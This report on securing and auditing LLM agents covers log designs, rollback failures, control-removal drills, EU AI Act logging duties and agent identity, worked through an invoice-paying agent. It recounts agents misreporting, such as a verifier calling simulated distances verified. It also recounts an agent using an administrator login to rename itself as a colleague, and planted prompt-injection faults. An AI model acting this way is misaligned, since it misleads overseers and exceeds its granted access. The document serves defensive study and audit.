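In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested how much an investigator loses when a log lacks particular records. They argue that many failures begin when a harness moves information from one place to another, such as when an email enters the prompt, a summary replaces a conversation, a note goes into memory or a rollback restores old files. Their software writes a record at each of eight such transfers, in a hash-chained log. Each record lists the input and output, where the information came from, who authorised the transfer and which checks ran.

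They built 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless but included approved actions, summaries, delegation and clean rollbacks, so that an over-suspicious log would raise false alarms. The other half contained planted faults, 20 of each of these kinds:

- a hostile instruction that carries a fake statement of its source
- a summary that drops one of the user's constraints
- a memory that gives a claim more authority than its source had
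- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves old values in the model server's cache
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted data

Shah and Kathrotia then compared four log designs. The first follows OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software. The second records only tool calls. The third uses the transfer records with fixed checks alone, and the fourth adds a language model to judge whether a reworded summary kept each constraint.

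| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry trace had no lasting record of approvals, so checks on it flagged many privileged actions that had been approved. Checks on the tool-call log raised no false alarms but missed tainted memories, reused approvals and stale caches. The fixed checks on the transfer records missed only constraints lost through rewording in a summary.

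Next they removed groups of fields from the full design and tried again to find the step where each fault began. Without the records of what each summary had changed, they found it in 83.3% of the faulty runs. The rate was 65.0% without the links to approvals and caches, and 48.3% without the lineage, the record of which data each piece of text came from.

As run counts, the full design traced 118 of the 120 faults, and the three removals lost 18, 40 and 60 of them. Those losses add up to exactly 118, as one would expect if each planted fault could be traced through only one group of fields. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that match the transfers they record, so the study shows that the fields work as intended. It doesn't measure how often real faults would leave such clean traces, or how many would leave none.

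The 120 harmless runs produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would mean one false alarm a day at 40 invoices a day. Shah and Kathrotia want broader tests on live agents in production. Recording was fast, with most transfers taking 12 to 22 microseconds and a summary taking about 82.

For the invoice agent, the middle result is probably the most useful. If the log lists every payment but doesn't link each payment to its approval, or each rollback to the session that followed it, an investigator could not find the origin of about a third of these faults. Engineers who build rollback separately from the log are likely to leave out those links.

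### Failures that a restore would repeat

The planted faults included two kinds of failed rollback. A related question is how often a perfect rollback would have rescued a run that failed without a planted fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. For each run, they identified where the error began, what spread it, whether anything contradicted it and what might have stopped it.

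In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

Even the 35 depend on somebody noticing the error, and the results for that are worse. In 68 of the runs, something in the history contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next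 action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem.

Even a good log and a good checkpoint can fail to help if no control reads the log while the agent is working. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. Fixing the terms of the task at the start could have caught 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world 43%. The reviewer has to read evidence that the agent didn't rely on. They cite a study of automated payment approval in which every reliable deception came through a source that the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

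These are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A language model made them, following written instructions, and most of its answers have no human labels to check them against. In the Who&When collection, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. The tasks were mostly questions and programming problems, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agent changed nothing outside its own workspace. Restoring an agent's state would probably suffice less often if the agent paid suppliers, because there would be more to undo.

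### Permission and reversibility

Wang, Wen and colleagues also write that valid format, permission and reversibility are "independent guarantees". This can be true even though the table above shows that rollback can't work without limits and approvals, because their claim is about actions and the table is about the mechanisms that control them.

An action can have either property without the other, as the invoice agent's work shows:

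| | Software can undo it | Software can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The payment role corrects a line in its own notes | The payment role pays an approved supplier £910 on a £91 invoice |
| Forbidden | The supplier desk rewrites the payment role's notes | The supplier desk emails one firm's bank details to another |

Confirming that a payment is permitted therefore doesn't tell an engineer whether the company can get the money back. A team with good backups can just as easily make the reverse mistake. It may give its agent broad permissions because it can always restore the data, and forget that the agent also sends emails, which backups can't undo.

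A backup survives only if the agent has no permission to delete it, and a single-use approval stays single-use only if a rollback can't restore it after it has been used.

In one of the researchers' examples, both properties fail in the same run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It used an administrator's login for the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex. The login allowed the renaming, though the task didn't require it. Restoring the agent's conversation would have ended the waiting but left two accounts named Alex Turner in the directory. A login with fewer permissions would have prevented the renaming, and a list of outside effects would have shown that the name needed to be changed back.

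### What one missing control costs

The same dependence affects how much money a company loses. Suppose the approval check fails and a fault makes the invoice agent repeatedly send £2,000 to approved suppliers, at its full rate of 20 payments an hour. The company hasn't yet set a daily limit, and nobody notices for six hours. By then the agent has paid out 20 × £2,000 × 6 = £240,000. If the company recovers 70%, it loses £72,000.

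In general, for a fault found within 24 hours,

loss = (1 − share recovered) × the smaller of (payments per hour × amount × hours) and the daily limit.

Changing one thing at a time shows what each control is worth in this case:

| The one change | Paid out | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | £240,000 | £72,000 |
| The approval check works, so nothing above £1,000 goes out | £120,000 | £36,000 |
| Somebody notices after one hour | £40,000 | £12,000 |
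| The log lists only half the payments, and nobody checks the bank statement | £240,000 | £156,000 |
| The company recovers nothing | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| The £10,000 daily limit works | £10,000 | £3,000 |

The daily limit reduces the loss the most, and it also changes how much the other controls help. With the limit in place, noticing the problem after one hour instead of six doesn't reduce the loss, because the agent reaches £10,000 with its fifth payment, in about a quarter of an hour. But the limit depends on its running total. If the agent restarts every hour and each restart resets the total, it can pay out £60,000 in the six hours, and the loss rises from £3,000 to £18,000. A test would have to include a restart to detect this failure.

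The 70% is the least certain figure here. If the money went to a fraudster, the company might recover almost none of it and lose £10,000 with the limit or £240,000 without it.

### Drills that disable one control

A company can find out how its controls depend on each other by deliberately breaking them in a copy of the system connected to a test account. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) did this with 16 copies of a program that controls agents' tool calls, each missing one check. Liu ran the same 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks on every copy, after confirming that an unaltered copy gave the expected results.

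Removing the check that matches each request to a permission let six attacks through, but seven of the 16 removals let no new attack through. In six of those seven, an extra test aimed at the missing check exposed a weakness. Either a later check had blocked the same attacks, or none of the 18 attacks was of the kind the missing check blocks. The seventh removal was of the audit log. Without it, the program still blocked every attack, but nobody could have shown afterwards what it had blocked or why.

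The invoice company will see the same effect if it switches off the record of used approvals and repeats a payment with the same reference. The payment service will refuse the duplicate, making the record seem unnecessary. Repeating the payment with a new reference, as in the first table, removes the payment service's protection from the test.

Disabling several controls at once can hide which one was blocking an action. A test of *Metis* (2026), a system that controls coding agents, removed a permission check and a filter on the list of tools at the same time. The forbidden action then went through, but the result doesn't show which of the two had been stopping it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes separate switches for permission filtering, validation and confirmation, so that testers can disable one at a time, but it leaves the full study for later. Such switches belong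 only in the test copy, because in the live system an attacker or an agent acting in error could use one to turn off the approval check.

For each of the six controls, the company could run the drill like this:

1. Make a fresh copy of the system and confirm that it refuses a payment it should refuse and makes one it should make.
2. Disable one control and nothing else.
3. Run an ordinary batch of invoices, then the attack or accident that this control should stop, then a crash and a restart.
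4. Count the bad payments that went out and the good ones that didn't.
5. Give the log to somebody who didn't run the drill, and ask what happened and which role did it.
6. Mark any trial that never reached the point of the test as inconclusive.

The last step prevents the common mistake of counting an attack that could not run as a successful defence. When Liu removed the approval step, three attacks failed because they targeted approval requests, which the program no longer issued. Liu recorded these results as inconclusive.

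After the six single drills, the company should test removing two controls at once. There are 15 pairs, and it can begin with those that limit the same loss. Suppose the approval check is down as before, the original £500,000 is in the account and the company recovers 70% of whatever goes out. Removing only the £2,000 ceiling on each payment changes nothing, because the daily limit still holds the loss to £3,000, so the ceiling would look worthless in a single drill. Removing only the daily limit raises the loss to £72,000. With both gone, a single payment can empty the account, and the company loses £150,000.

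## Judging an agent's controls from outside: laws, standards and evidence

The company can run these drills because it owns the system and can break a copy of it. An auditor, a regulator or a firm thinking of buying the invoice agent usually gets a demonstration and some documents, which may be complete even if the controls don't work. An outsider therefore has to ask whether each legal duty or assurance calls for a working control, a record, or only a statement of what the company intends.

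### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's binding duties on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that can put a stand-alone system in that class under Annex III. Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

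Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent. They would if the company also used it to screen job applicants. A brochure's claim that a payment agent "complies with the AI Act" isn't evidence that the agent keeps a log.

For high-risk systems, the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it:

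| Article | Who | Duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Working control |
| 14 | Provider | Build it so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Working control |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Record |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Record |
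| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Staffing |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. The article doesn't mention approvals, refused actions or protection against tampering, so a log that has no approval field or that any administrator can edit might satisfy it.

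Six months is the minimum under Article 19, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and data-protection law can change it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Logs kept for six months would have covered the stationery firm's January overpayment, discovered in March, but not a fraud that the company discovers when it closes its books at year-end.

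Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, among other things, a stop button or something similar, which an auditor can press. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine too much, which is much harder to inspect. If a finance manager has approved 500 payments in a row, an auditor can't tell from the approvals alone whether she read them carefully. The company can test this by slipping false proposals into her queue and recording whether she catches them, which gives the auditor better evidence than her job description does.

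None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The amendment itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reason that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Once the EU publishes the standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the duties they cover. Until then, auditors have no official standard for judging whether a log's contents are sufficient.

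The amendment also relaxed the duty to have a plan for monitoring AI systems after sale. Providers still need a plan, but the Commission will issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 instead of a binding template, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The duty is mostly paperwork, since having a plan doesn't prove that anybody follows it.

### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and cyber agencies

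Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) calls it the first framework specifically for agents and says it recommends limiting risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, installing technical controls and enabling end users to take responsibility. Because these are only recommendations, a supplier that says it follows the framework still has to show which controls it installed.

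The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this work doesn't yet give another party a way to check an agent's conduct against the authority its owner gave it. For now, an auditor has to work from NIST's call for tamper-proof logs and its general catalogue of security controls, whose baselines leave out the reference monitor.

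A buyer can require a supplier to follow guidance, such as the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on deterministic safeguards, by writing it into the contract. For an agent outside the AI Act's high-risk class, the contract may be the only thing that requires any of these controls.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system come with an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions. Five of them follow the conditions that a log must meet for an audit, and the sixth asks what happens when the log is missing. If the company has built everything described so far, its card might read:

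| Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Emails read, forms, proposals, refusals and payments, with all their arguments |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Approvals, retries, rollbacks and restarts, but not the model's internal reasoning |
| Which policies can software check from the record? | Approved account, £2,000 ceiling, £10,000 in 24 hours, approval above £1,000. Not "query anything that looks odd" |
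| What chain of responsibility does it show? | From the email to the supplier desk, the payment role and any approver |
| What protects it from changes? | A signed hash chain, with the latest fingerprint sent to an outside auditor each evening. Up to a day's entries have no outside anchor |
| What if the log is missing? | The bank statement shows payments, and separate records show approvals and refusals. Nothing recovers an approval that nobody recorded |

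The most useful parts of a card are the gaps it lists, and a buyer should be suspicious of one that lists none. Nian and colleagues filled one in for AEGIS, their own tool-call firewall, and reported that it only partly traces delegation between agents and has no built-in way to recover from missing logs.

The seller fills in the card, so an auditor should treat it as a list of claims to test. Nian and colleagues give no figures for how complete a log must be, and they haven't yet audited a deployed system from end to end against all five conditions.

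### Evidence to ask for

Four demonstrations would test most of what the invoice agent's card claims. The company can stage all of them in a day on a test account, as long as the auditor chooses the details:

1. **A refused payment.** The auditor asks for £2,001 to an approved supplier, with a valid approval attached, so that only the £2,000 ceiling can stop it. Staff send it through the payment tool and then from a script. An ordinary £200 payment should follow, because a system that is switched off also refuses everything.
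2. **A log that someone else verifies.** The auditor takes a copy, recalculates the fingerprints with separate software, and compares them with one that the company sent out before it knew about the audit. The auditor then picks payments from the bank statement and looks for them in the log. Starting from the log would never reveal a missing entry.
3. **A timed restore.** The auditor names a date, and staff restore the ledger from backup to an empty machine while somebody times them. They have finished when the ledger agrees with the bank statement for that date. They should also roll the agent back and try to reuse a spent approval, which the paying program must refuse.
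4. **A revoked credential.** Somebody revokes the agent's credential halfway through a batch, then tries it immediately, after ten minutes and from a script. Any payment that goes through is a failure, even if the supplier explains that the service remembers old permissions for a while.

An auditor who checks only a small sample of payments against the log can easily miss gaps in it. If 5% of payments are missing from the log, a random sample of 60 from the bank statement has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the chance is only 45%. Software can compare all 14,600 of a year's payments with the log, so the auditor should ask for the full comparison.

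A screenshot of the settings is much weaker evidence, since it shows that somebody typed in a limit but not that every payment stays within it. A certificate applies to the version the certifier tested. The auditor should record the versions of the model, harness and policy, and the company should repeat the demonstrations when any of them changes.

### Tracing an agent to a legal person

Suppose the supplier desk emails one firm's bank details to another, and the injured firm wants compensation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents aren't legal entities, so the firm has to claim against a person or a company. The paper describes a way to make this possible, called identity binding, in which someone authenticates a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be made public.

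Here the injured firm knows which company is responsible because it deals with that company every month. Responsibility is harder to trace when the agent comes from a stranger. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no digital identity framework in force as of November 2026 covered AI agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would link software to the electronic identity of its owner or lawful manager. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, proposing that agents transact through a new kind of legal entity and present signed credentials, which other parties would check much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

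China has several schemes for connecting and identifying agents. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the country's standards body announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to remedy weak traceability and identity management. By late July, organisations had received more than 2,000 identity codes for their agents, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). A separate identity network began trial operation in Beijing, then in Xiamen in September, according to Xinhuanet's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

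### China's two separate stores

Another Chinese design would let the authorities trace an agent to its owner while hiding the owner from everyone the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, described it in July 2026, when its builders had finished it and planned a public launch by the end of September. Some of the paper's authors work for the state bodies that run it. For an individual's agent, it works like this:

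1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity once, including their face. It passes a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a government data agency.
2. The person registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential linking the agent to that person's pseudonymous identifier.
3. The agent uses the credential to prove to a service, call by call, that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof but doesn't learn the name.
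4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the Ministry to identify its owner.

The Ministry stores people's names separately from the Center's records of agents, so a thief who copied only one of the two stores couldn't connect any agent to a person. For a company's agent, a state register of organisations takes the Ministry's place.

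He and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Both stores belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. They concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. The system doesn't notify the person being traced. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check the whole trace. An injured party can't learn the owner's name without starting a legal process, and a fraudster can pay somebody else to register an agent, so the trace may end at the wrong person.

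Two other limits affect controls like the invoice agent's. Sub-agents that share their parent's key can't be distinguished from it. A revoked credential keeps working until the next call that a service checks, and some services may not check at all because registration is voluntary.

Even a perfect trace establishes only whose agent made a payment of £910, not whether the payment was within the agent's authority, so the company's own log is still necessary.

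### The Accountability Horizon

Finding the company doesn't determine how much responsibility belongs to the manager who approved a payment, the engineer who set the limit or the agent itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that past a certain level of autonomy, which they call the Accountability Horizon, there is no legitimate way to divide this responsibility.

Their model is a network of people and agents who influence one another. Any division of responsibility has to meet four conditions:

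- Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they didn't affect.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The difficulty arises in loops that include both people and agents. For example, the finance manager rejects a proposal, the payment role revises it, and she looks at it again. For each agent in a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the smallest product. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of n members, the shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

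Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. The paper's invented hospital system scores 0.175, and its invented trading system scores 0.621. If the trading system's score rises to 0.700, nobody can bear 10% of the responsibility. A system with no such loops never reaches the horizon, however autonomous its agents are.

The manager and the payment role form a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. If one proposal in ten falls outside what she would approve, and the agent's beliefs are 60% independent of hers, Λ is only 0.06. But these inputs are guesses, and Tibebu and Shemtaga have no measurements from real deployments either. All 3,000 of their simulated systems behaved as predicted, and they describe this result as a check of the model's internal consistency.

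The assumptions fit some deployments badly. Each agent's behaviour must be, at least approximately, a mixture of what its supervisor would do and its own policy. Anyone who affects an outcome must be able to foresee it to some degree. The network must stay fixed, but real agents start sub-agents as they work. Feedback must also settle into a single equilibrium, which may never happen if an agent keeps rewording a refused proposal.

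The proof also seems to have a gap. Suppose a loop of three decides whether a payment goes out, and Λ is 0.7. According to the bound, no member can give either outcome more than a 30% chance. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so the bound can't hold for both outcomes, and the impossibility result depends on the bound.

The claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the horizon is also doubtful. If three people, with no AI involved, cause an accident that each thought 1% likely, the conditions limit their combined share of the responsibility to 3%.

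Courts don't limit responsibility in this way. As Tibebu and Shemtaga note, joint and several liability lets a court hold several defendants liable together for a harm it can't divide. Their network also leaves out the company, which an injured supplier would usually sue. They conclude that extra audit and transparency can't help a system past the horizon unless these measures reduce its autonomy. A regulator shouldn't accept this proof as grounds for rejecting a duty to keep logs, though a firm might cite it for that purpose. Loops are still a good reason to log every round of proposals and refusals, because the final approval alone doesn't show who shaped the decision.

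### Whether the law should require technical controls

An outsider can check an enforced control. A regulator can watch an over-limit payment of £2,001 fail, but has no comparable way to check an instruction to be careful. People outside the company also bear some of the harm. PocketOS's customers lost access to their bookings because of a token they didn't know about, and a supplier whose bank details leak had no say in what the agent could read. Voluntary controls therefore depend on the company caring about other people's losses.

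Opponents can point out that the software is cheap but the people who test it are expensive. If tests and an outside audit cost £15,000 a year, the invoice company would pay about £1 per invoice, while a firm that pays two invoices a day would pay about £20 per invoice. Nian and colleagues reply that cost and privacy should shape what a company records, but aren't reasons to give up on audits. That is a fair answer for logging, but a small firm would still have to pay its auditor.

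Detailed rules also go out of date. A law that required a person to approve every action would have seemed prudent in 2025, before Anthropic's test showed how rarely people refuse a dangerous command. A law that only requires a result, such as effective oversight, lasts longer. But someone must then write standards that define what meets the requirement, and the EU's standards were so late that they helped delay its legal duties by 16 months.

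The most likely failure is that companies comply only on paper. A company can keep logs for six months without reading them, appoint an overseer who approves everything and file a monitoring plan that nobody opens, and its documents would still look fine. This is a strong objection to a law that inspectors enforce by reading documents, but it is much weaker if they test the controls by attempting forbidden payments.

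The case for compulsory controls is therefore strongest for agents that can do irreversible harm to people outside the company, and weak for an agent that tidies its owner's files. A law requiring controls should specify the tests they must pass and let engineers choose the mechanism. It could require that a payment above the declared limit fail whatever route the agent uses, and that a revoked credential stop working within a stated time. A company could then replace its hash chain or approval screen with something better without waiting for the law to change. But an inspector could not test an instruction such as "query anything that looks odd" by attempting a single forbidden call, so the law would leave the agent's judgement largely unregulated.
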